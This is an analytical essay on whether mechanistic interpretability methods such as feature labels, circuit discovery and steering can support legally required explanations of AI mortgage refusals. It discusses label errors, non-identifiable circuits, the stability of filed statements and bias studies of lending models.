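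The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies that researchers adopted case by case. This is its reply to the objection that these failures call for better methods rather than more statistics. Statistics will not solve everything, however, because two different circuits can both beat random networks and fit the evidence equally well.

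### How much fidelity a narrow claim needs

An explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole computation, and an American notice has to give only the principal reasons. In the mortgage graph, the low credit score, at -1.5, would remain a principal reason unless the unexplained -0.3 were the sum of quite large influences that mostly cancel out. The claim that the model would have approved *but for* the score has much less room for error, because the predicted margin is only +0.3.

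This defence seems right to me, but it needs a test. Otherwise, a lender could excuse any poor explanation by calling it partial. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network and judges it by its average error in predicting the results of interventions. The analyst should choose interventions that bear on her claim and that she did not use to build the explanation, write down what the explanation predicts, and only then run them. Her choice of interventions can still favour her explanation, so she has to report which ones she chose.

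Wang and colleagues similarly tested their account on new inputs. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they reasoned that repeating both names should cause errors. The model then predicted the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in control sentences of the same form. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, so the result supports their account but doesn't show that it was needed to find them.

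For the mortgage refusal, the results might look like this:

| Features removed | Predicted margin | Measured margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| High loan-to-value ratio | -0.3 | -0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stable income | -2.0 | -1.7 | 0.3 |
| Low credit score and high loan-to-value ratio | +1.2 | +0.5 | 0.7 |

The average error is 0.35. Predicting that the margin would stay at -1.2 in every case would have given an average error of 1.05, so the graph removes about two thirds of the error. It also predicts all four decisions correctly. This is reasonable support for naming the credit score and the ratio as principal reasons. But the average error is larger than the +0.3 that the but-for claim relied on, so the lender should base that claim on the measured +0.1 and not on the graph. The last row suggests that the two influences don't simply add up. To tell the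 applicant what would happen with both a better score and a smaller loan, the lender should change both figures on the form and run the model again.

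## Do the names given to features say what the features do?

In the mortgage graph, the analyst or her software named groups of features "low credit score" and "stable income". Removing a group and measuring the new margin tests whether the group mattered to the refusal, but not whether its name is accurate. The applicant will see only the names, so if they are wrong, the lender could send a false notice even though the experiment was sound.

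Suppose one of the graph's "other features" is labelled "unstable employment" and lowered the margin by 0.4. That label would look normal in an adverse action notice or an audit file. To use it, the lender needs evidence that unstable employment is what activates the feature, and separate evidence that the feature pushed this decision towards refusal.

### How a feature gets its name

Dictionaries contain far too many features for people to name by hand, so a language model usually writes a short description from the passages that activate each feature most. A second model, acting as a judge, then uses the description to predict which of a fresh set of passages will activate the feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use the score

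label score = correct predictions / passages tested

Other versions compare the predicted and actual strength of the activation. All of them measure when the feature is active, not how it affects the output.

The score also depends on which passages the test uses. Suppose the "unstable employment" feature actually responds to the word "contract". In a test of 100 passages, the feature is active on 50, of which 45 are about temporary contracts and 5 are about contracts of sale. The judge gets only those 5 wrong, so the score is 0.95. Now suppose the test uses 100 mortgage applications that all mention the property's contract of sale, and only 10 of the applicants have unstable jobs. The feature is active on all 100, but the label predicts activation on only 10, so the score drops to 0.10. The other 90 applicants could be given a reason that doesn't apply to them.

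Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure in 2023 warned about the problem. The test cannot distinguish a label that describes what a feature does from one that describes something correlated with it, and the second kind may fail when the data change. A lender should therefore at least score labels on its own applications. Ablation would not reveal a wrong label, because removing the feature raises the margin by 0.4 whatever the feature is called.

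### Mislabelled features in a real model

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels held up well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee passages in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model's favourite drink coffee instead of a margarita. Others did not:

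| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | Was active on "coffin" too; suppressing it made the model avoid "coffin" and write "casket" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Was active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Was active on exposure in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Was silent on "coffee" alone, but active on "cup of poison" |
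| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Was active on more than 96% of all tokens |
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | Changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer when amplified slightly, and to tennis when amplified more |

The climate-change label may come from how software collects the examples. A labeller that reads only the passages with the strongest activations misses the feature's weak activity nearly everywhere else.

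Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and give no error rate, so nobody can use this study to estimate how many labels are wrong. They also can't always tell what failed. The "exposure" feature may combine several concepts, or o4-mini may have described a single concept badly. But a few counterexamples are enough to support their main conclusion that a description alone does not show whether a feature will behave as described. The coffin example is the most worrying for a lender, because reviewers are unlikely to question a label as ordinary as "references to coffee".

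### One concept, several features

Even accurate labels may divide a concept arbitrarily. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, one with 4 million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. This need not be a mistake, since the narrower features may respond to different aspects of the city, but their labels may not describe those differences correctly. Ronge and colleagues found five features with labels about coffee in one layer of Llama and chose ten terms to suit each label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups.

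Splitting can change which reasons the applicant is given. Suppose that in another application, employment lowers the margin by 0.9 in total. A small dictionary might have one employment feature with a contribution of -0.9, which would be near the top of any list of principal reasons. A larger one might have six, for short tenure, agency work, probation periods and so on, at -0.15 each. None of these would be on the list, and pruning might remove some of them from the graph. The network and its decision are the same in both cases. The analyst has to group related features before she ranks them, and she has only the labels and her own judgement to go on.

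*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature does not activate on some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature activates instead. Training encourages this because activating one specific feature that also carries the general information incurs a smaller penalty than activating both. An "unstable employment" feature might activate for most kinds of irregular work but not for fruit picking, if the dictionary has a separate feature for harvests. When a fruit picker is refused a mortgage, an analyst who removes the employment feature sees no change in the margin and wrongly concludes that employment played no part. Ronge and colleagues found a similar gap, though they do not call it absorption. A feature labelled "words related to coffee" activated on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms they tried.

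Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives the right list of features. SAEs of different sizes yield different units, so the question "which features caused the refusal?" has an answer only for a particular dictionary.

### Good labels and actual effects

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better labels are also better for controlling a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, varying the design and the number of features active at once. For each SAE, they scored a sample of labels and then steered the model with the labelled features. A judge rated whether the resulting text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's coefficient, which, if there are no ties, is

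(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So the label score provides only a little information about a feature's effects.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. Steering scores more than doubled on all three models, but the highest was only 0.399 out of 2. SAEs with better labels gained no more from this selection than the others (coefficient -0.069, indistinguishable from zero). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective features. That seems too strong, because they measured how much each SAE improved, not how well it steered afterwards. They also compared whole SAEs, so their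 results cannot show whether any particular label is right.

A proof in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) helps to explain why the link is weak. The paper studies the scores that researchers use to find relevant features, which usually measure how closely a feature's activity tracks some behaviour across ordinary prompts. In one example, two numbers in an activation are always equal, but the network uses only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing. More prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ. In general, if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed prompts never varied, those observations cannot determine the size or sign of its effect. The same limit applies to a lender's past applications, which are also observations.

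The experiments covered four models and eleven tasks. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Across all removals that had an effect, a linear fit to ordinary prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 17–35% of the time, depending on the model. Gradients, which are also the basis of attribution patching, predicted it correctly 91–97% of the time.

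The first range isn't quite as bad as it looks, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no effect as wrong. The linear fit often predicted no effect because it used only the last position in the text, where many of the features were inactive. Gradients also became inaccurate for most features when the researchers steered at five times the highest activation they had observed.

Guo and colleagues did not test labels, but a label score is also based on when a feature is active, so it has the same limitation. A score of 0.95 for "unstable employment" doesn't show whether the feature counts against the applicant. It might help them, if later layers use it as evidence that a low income is temporary. Finding the direction of the feature's effect requires an intervention or a gradient.

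### Models that describe activations in sentences

Some newer methods don't use a dictionary of features. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them, so an analyst could ask whether the mortgage model represents the applicant's job as unstable. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), training one for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about 10 hours on an H100 chip, far less than transcoders need.

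However, the answers are hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that they are plain text with no sign of how certain the oracle is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It could then report unstable employment because it had recovered the applicant's job history and drawn its own conclusion, even if the mortgage model had drawn no such conclusion.

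In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a check into training. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the describer on summaries written by Claude and then penalizing it for moving far from that style.

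Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, "the fruit picker who applied on 3 March" might be enough for a loan officer to find the right file, but it doesn't explain why the loan was refused.

Besides using reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims about the input text, and it found that a substantial share were false. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks cannot cover claims about the model's own reasoning, which are the ones a lender would want to use.

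They tested some of those claims by intervening. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a task that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the task. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction. A lender would face the same ambiguity if it edited "unstable employment" to "stable employment" in a description and the model then approved the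 loan.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) contains the test closest to an applicant's question. Bazzani and Mossing gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B. A small square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran the model again to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to work out the answer from a description of the model's activation.

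Their improved method produced fewer false claims and did better on most of their other tests, but did not do better on this one. They cite similar work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in which several activation-based techniques were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The lender can still find that out by editing the form and running the model again.

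### From a label to a stated reason

Labels can still help the lender, depending on how it uses them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. SAEs have done poorly at acting on known concepts. The paper cites a study of 113 detection tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the activations themselves, and another in which asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature. SAEs have done better at discovery, for example when researchers looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers respond. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts too.

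Features may be more useful for suggesting concepts than for detection or steering because of what happens when a feature is unreliable. In detection and steering, its errors go straight into the result. But once a feature has suggested a concept, a person or a language model can label which texts contain that concept and use those labels to test the idea, without using the feature's activations again.

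A lender should use a label such as "unstable employment" to decide what to test, rather than copy it into a notice. In our example, the analyst would look up where in the application the feature was active and find the phrase "contract of sale". Changing this to "purchase agreement" raises the margin from -1.2 to -0.8, while replacing the applicant's three short jobs with one long one leaves it at -1.2. The notice should therefore not mention employment. It shouldn't mention the contract either, since every applicant has one and it lowers all their margins equally, but the lender has found a defect in its model. If changing the job history had moved the margin instead, the lender could have named employment as a factor, with the edited application as evidence.

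This procedure works best for concepts that the analyst can change in the text without changing much else. The model's impression of the whole file, such as how well organized the applicant seems, would be hard to edit without changing other things. The procedure also tests only the concepts that the labels suggested. If an analyst searches a mortgage model's dictionary for a feature labelled "race" and finds none, the model may still use race through a feature with another name or several small ones.

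## Would a second analyst reach the same account?

Suppose the applicant disputes the refusal and a court appoints its own expert, who gets the model and the application but not the first analyst's graph. The expert compares the refusal with an approved application whose credit score is 700 instead of 720, ablates with values from individual applications instead of averages, and uses a different dictionary of features. All of these choices are defensible. If the expert names different features from those in the lender's file, the judge can't tell from the disagreement alone whether either analyst made a mistake.

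Two analysts may reach different accounts of the same decision without either making a mistake. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the chosen criteria single it out from its rivals. The term comes from statistics. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't tell whether they are 4 and 6 or 3 and 7, and more data of the same kind won't help. Analysts can also disagree because one was careless or looked at too few examples, which better work can fix. Resolving a lack of identifiability takes a different kind of evidence or a stricter criterion.

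### Small networks with many valid explanations

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. One strategy was to find a circuit and then work out what it computes, and the other was to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. The team found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed the intervention tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

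Suppose a tiny network flags a mortgage file if exactly one of two borrowers has signed it. Two of its neurons detect "at least one has signed" and "both have signed". Two others detect "only the first has signed" and "only the second has signed". Either pair is enough to give the right answer for all four possible files, so two analysts could each present a circuit with no errors and describe different procedures. They could also disagree about a single neuron. If its value is the number of borrowers who have signed, one analyst might call it "at least one signature" and the other "number of signatures", and both readings would fit the network's answers.

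A forum post on the same problem, *how far can observation take us*, concludes that comparing candidate circuits by their inputs and outputs is not enough to choose between them, even on inputs far outside the training data. Interventions rule out more candidates, but in the study by Méloux and colleagues, several algorithms still remained.

### A mapping that can fit anything

Intervention tests also depend on how the analyst translates activations into the terms of her explanation. In *causal abstraction*, she writes the proposed procedure as a short algorithm with intermediate quantities, such as "the credit score is too low". Software then learns a mapping that converts activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each quantity. To test the mapping, she swaps one quantity's coordinates between applications and converts the result back into activations, much like the carry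 test in the MIB benchmark. If the algorithm predicts the results of nearly all the swaps, she concludes that the network implements it.

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which roughly amount to rotating the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be fitted perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that

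1. the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
2. every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
3. at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
5. the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every application produces distinct activations, a flexible enough mapping can identify the application from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The analyst then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

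Sutter and colleagues found that software can learn such mappings in practice. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names in Wang and colleagues' name-completion task. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap in language models with random weights. It also fitted trained models too small to do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model that could do the task. But in another experiment, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping, including flexible ones, probably because the mapping network was too small.

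If any mapping between a network's internal states and a program's variables is allowed, a lender could "show" that its network runs either Program A, which always checks the loan-to-value ratio, or Program B, which skips that check when the credit score is too low. For an applicant whose score is too low, the lender could then claim either that it considered the ratio or that it didn't.

Limiting the mapping to linear functions avoids this, but the conclusion then depends on the network storing information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes doesn't, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. The court's expert could at least check whether the same kind of mapping fits randomized copies of the network equally well.

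### Two accounts of the same network behaviour

Researchers have already published conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues recount a dispute about how small networks learn group operations. These are rules for combining two things into a third of the same kind, such as adding hours on a clock face. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023, and Stander and colleagues contradicted it in 2024. Both papers were peer-reviewed and seemed credible. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that each was partly right, but that differences in experimental method meant their results could not be compared directly.

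Although these networks were far simpler than a language model that reads mortgage applications, specialists needed about two years to reconcile the accounts, much longer than the 30 days an American creditor has to send its notice.

### How often would the filed statement change?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this sort of disagreement would matter in a regulatory file. The study used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. Instead of asking several analysts to explain the model, Mahale ran software with every combination of seven choices an analyst has to make:

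- how to score connections when searching for the circuit;
- how to ablate the rest of the network;
- how to alter the comparison prompts;
- how to measure the circuit's performance;
- how strict a threshold to apply;
- which wording of the prompts to use;
- which random sample of prompts to use.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale calls each combination of options a specification. Mahale fixed the plan and the success criteria before the main run. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

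A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might put in its Annex IV documentation. The main version gave the layers that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Using a program instead of a language model prevented variation in wording from adding to the disagreement.

The main result is the *flip rate*, the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements:

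flip rate = 1 − (pairs with the same statement / all pairs)

For example, suppose the answer is the early layers in five of ten analyses, the late layers in three and the middle layers in two. Of the 45 possible pairs of analyses, 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much higher than 89%.

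The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. These statements contradict each other about where the behaviour is located. The circuits behind them also differed, with the median pair sharing only 4% of the connections found in either circuit.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is stable enough to file, called *filability*. A statement is filable at tolerance α if

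share of specifications that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, the loosest in the study, at least 80% of specifications must agree. The 41.1% here falls far short.

Agreeing on one setting in advance helped less than one might expect. If everyone measured performance in the same way, the flip rate would still be 59.4%, and fixing any other single setting left it above 70%. Circuit size mattered more:

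| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Full statement, all settings vary | 73.2% |
| Statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Only the layers, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Only the layers, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

More than a quarter of pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagreed about which layers dominated. Randomly chosen circuits disagreed more often, as the last row shows, so the searches did find something. The pooled flip rate is nevertheless lower for random circuits (67.7%) than for discovered ones (73.2%). Mahale explains that a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of GPT-2 small and so always leads to the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable.

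### How far Mahale's result applies

Mahale's paper is a preprint by a single author about one small, old model and one task. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a modern language model that reads whole documents. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on another small model, Pythia-160m, and defined what would count as a failure to replicate. As of the paper's 12 August 2026 version, the replication had not been run, and no results appear to have come out since.

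Another weakness is that more than half of the specifications produced no circuit and were discarded. Comprehensiveness lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications, while sufficiency lost 78%. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the final results instead of the planned 25%. Mahale reports this imbalance, but a different threshold rule might have produced a different flip rate.

The grid also gives every combination of settings equal weight, but most analysts would probably start from a tool's defaults or from published advice, so two of them would agree more often than two random specifications. The flip rate may therefore overstate how often honest analysts would disagree. It may still give a fair idea of how much freedom a lender would have to search the grid for the answer it wanted, because the lender could cite a published precedent for every setting it used.

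The most important limitation for our lender is that the statements describe which layers of a network dominated a decision, and no law requires that information. Two circuits in different layers might both support "the model relied mainly on the credit score". Mahale also tested statements for the affected person, which begin by naming the part of the input involved. In the simplest version, there were only two possible statements. The more common one came from 72.9% of specifications, narrowly missing the 80% mark, and the flip rate was 39.5%. These statements are closer to what an applicant would receive, but the test still used sentences containing two names rather than loans.

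The advantage of filability as a rule for regulators is that nobody has to decide which settings are correct. But it measures only agreement, and if all the available methods share a flaw, they can produce the same false statement. A vague statement such as "the model used its attention layers" would also pass easily. The provider draws up the list of acceptable settings and could leave out those that give a different result, even though Mahale's protocol requires a citation for each one listed. An authority would have to control the list and require a statement specific enough that it could be false.

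### Different circuits, one computation

A more basic objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. If so, much of the disagreement between analysts is harmless, because they are describing the same computation in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, so the correct next word is D. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They used five Pythia models, which are open language models of different sizes. For each model, they drew three fresh samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control group, and extracted one circuit per sample, for a total of 75.

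The circuits looked different. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), pairs of circuits for different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for pairs from the same band. Circuits for rare words were also slightly larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

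The functional tests didn't support that conclusion. A circuit extracted from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts, the four larger models followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and whether both prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The researchers call the misleading structural differences *phantom specialization*.

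To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling an answer from memory, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the two sets of circuits overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

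Not all the copying circuits were interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from common words got only 72% of rare-word examples right, while circuits extracted from rare words got 92% of common-word examples right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits.

### Mahale's answer

Mahale replies that circuits with the same function should succeed and fail on the same sentences. In the GPT-2 study, two circuits agreed about whether a sentence came out right or wrong only 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

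kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so chance alone would have produced almost all of the 60% agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

This is a reasonable test, but the result is less decisive than it looks. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half the sentences right. That is no better than guessing if the model only had to prefer one name over the other, and circuits that barely perform a task are weak evidence that there are several ways to perform it. Among the largest circuits, accuracy rose to about 95% and agreement to 92%, but kappa stayed close to zero because their few errors fell on different sentences. Either different mechanisms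 or noise from the ablations could cause this.

In the copying study, circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. This range isn't directly comparable with Mahale's 60%, because more accurate circuits agree more often by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The activation swaps and the tests on new samples are better evidence that the copying circuits share a mechanism.

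Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed how the search worked. Mahale also used faster, gradient-based methods. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these on the copying task, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, at sizes where their slower method recovered 79–99%. Some of the instability Mahale found may therefore come from weak search methods. Both findings could be right, because one good method may keep finding interchangeable circuits while a regulator that accepts any published method would receive some that are not.

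### Repeating the analysis

Even with fixed settings, a single search does not recover details reliably. In the largest copying model, only 21–27% of the connections for a given frequency band appeared in all three samples. Separately, Méloux and colleagues treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate whose variance analysts should measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that gradient-based scores vary a great deal from input to input.

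The usual remedy is to repeat the search and keep the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping those selected in most runs raised circuit accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repetition is harder when an analyst is explaining a single refusal, because there is only one application to sample. She could reword the form or add similar applications, but this might change the mechanism she is trying to explain. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which different sentence templates for the name-completion task produced systematically different circuits.

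### Claims that could stay the same

Some claims may hold even when the circuits beneath them change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing which parts of an explanation survive a change of conditions. It cites *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which followed circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters during training. The algorithms stayed fairly consistent while the components implementing them changed. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that independently trained sparse autoencoders can yield different individual features that occupy the same wider region of activation space.

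In the mortgage case, the safest claim is about how changing the credit score on the form affects the margin. This claim doesn't involve a circuit, and anyone who makes the same change and runs the same model should get essentially the same new margin. A claim about where information travels, such as how much of the score's effect had reached the last position by layer 18, is less stable because it depends on the choice of comparison application and scale. The claim the applicant needs least, that a particular attention head or feature caused the refusal, is also the most likely to change.

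The stability of the ranking of reasons matters more to the lender, but none of these studies tested it on a lending decision. The lender could test it by applying Mahale's rule to its own statements. For example, an analyst might rerun the mortgage analysis with 20 defensible combinations of dictionary, ablation method and comparison application, and find that the credit score ranks first in 17 runs and the loan-to-value ratio first in the other three, with both in the top two every time. The claim that the credit score mattered most would then have 85% agreement, which passes at a tolerance of 20% but fails at 10%. A notice that names both factors without ranking them would be the same under every combination, even if no two of the 20 circuits matched.

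## What has been found in lending, hiring and medical decisions?

Much of the evidence on mechanistic interpretability so far comes from tasks where no one has a legal right to an explanation, such as completing a sentence about Mary and John. Researchers have also applied its tools to mortgage applications, CVs and hospital records. Most of them wanted to find or reduce bias, and few tried to explain why a particular person got a particular answer.

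### Names on a mortgage application

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran the experiment closest to our lender's case. Both work at the Bank of England, but their paper is a preliminary draft and does not state the Bank's policy. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Each six-line application listed a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, a loan-to-value ratio and a county. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans. The model could only approve or deny.

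The model approved 409 of the applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 of those with Black-associated names (27.13%). Its decision differed within 22 pairs. It approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 of them, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size (p = 0.83).

Although approval rates were equal, the name made the difference to the decision in those 22 pairs, in the interventionist sense, because nothing else differed within each pair. This swap of names left the decision unchanged in the other 1,478 pairs. Most of the 22 were probably borderline cases that any small change to the text might have tipped, and swapping two names associated with the same race would show whether race had anything to do with it. Even so, an applicant in one of those 22 pairs would have a reasonable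 complaint, which the averages would hide.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the activations at the last position in the text. For each pair, they subtracted the activation for the White-associated name from the one for the Black-associated name, then averaged the differences over all pairs to get one vector per layer. The vector's length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The network therefore carried information about the names most of the way to its answer, although the vector was only about 1% of the size of the activations in the two layers they checked. As with a probe that recovers an applicant's income bracket, this doesn't show that the model used the information.

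To find out whether it could affect decisions, they steered the model:

new activation = original activation ± strength × average difference

A plus sign pushes the application towards the average for Black-associated names, and a minus sign pushes it the other way. Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. Pushing the 32 towards the Black-associated average, at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24, turned nearly all of their approvals into denials. Pushing the 31 in the opposite direction had little effect, and neither push turned many denials into approvals. They conclude that the model has a hidden bias that works mainly in one direction.

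### What could change a decision and what did

A strength of 1 corresponds roughly to the average change that a real swap of names makes in that layer. At layer 24, that change was about 1% of the activation, so a strength of 40 added a vector about 40% as large as the activation, far more than any name on a form would produce.

Suppose our lender runs the same experiment on the refused applicant, whose margin is -1.2. A push of strength 40 towards the White-associated average raises the margin by 1.6, and the model approves. If the effect is proportional, a push of strength 1 adds 0.04, so a different name would have moved the margin to about -1.16 and the model would still have refused. Networks often don't respond proportionally to large pushes, so the true effect of the name might be larger or smaller. The lender can measure it by changing the name on the form and running the model again.

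The steering experiment therefore shows that amplifying information about names could change a decision, but the matched applications suggest that names made no difference to the great majority of these decisions. Supervisors still have good reason to care about the steering result, because a lender may later alter its prompt or retrain its model. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that deliberate attempts to undermine the model's even treatment of the two groups succeeded. They argue that auditors should therefore test internal representations as well as outputs, which seems reasonable. But their steering results would not justify telling an applicant that the model refused the loan because of a name.

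Tripathy and Buckmann ran a useful check with vectors built from pairs of names associated with the *same* race. These placebo vectors flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, and the experiment multiplied every vector by the same strengths without first making their lengths equal. The placebos therefore changed the model's activations less, and it is hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from race and how much from vector length. The same doubt applies to another test, in which they added vectors from late layers at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, but it is also much longer than layer 24's own vector.

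The asymmetry is also hard to interpret, because flip rates count only decisions whose margin crosses zero. If most refused applicants were far below zero, a push could raise their margins considerably without producing any approvals. The change in margin would be a better measure, for the same reason as in activation patching.

Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the two groups about equally despite a growing internal difference between them. In Qwen2.5, steering mainly affected applicants with Black-associated names and worked in later layers, while in Llama it did not reliably flip decisions. Where steering had an effect, the two permitted answers had a combined probability below one half, a sign that steering was disrupting the model's output as a whole. All three models showed roughly equal outcomes alongside internal differences, but the claim about which group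 the hidden information would hurt did not hold across them.

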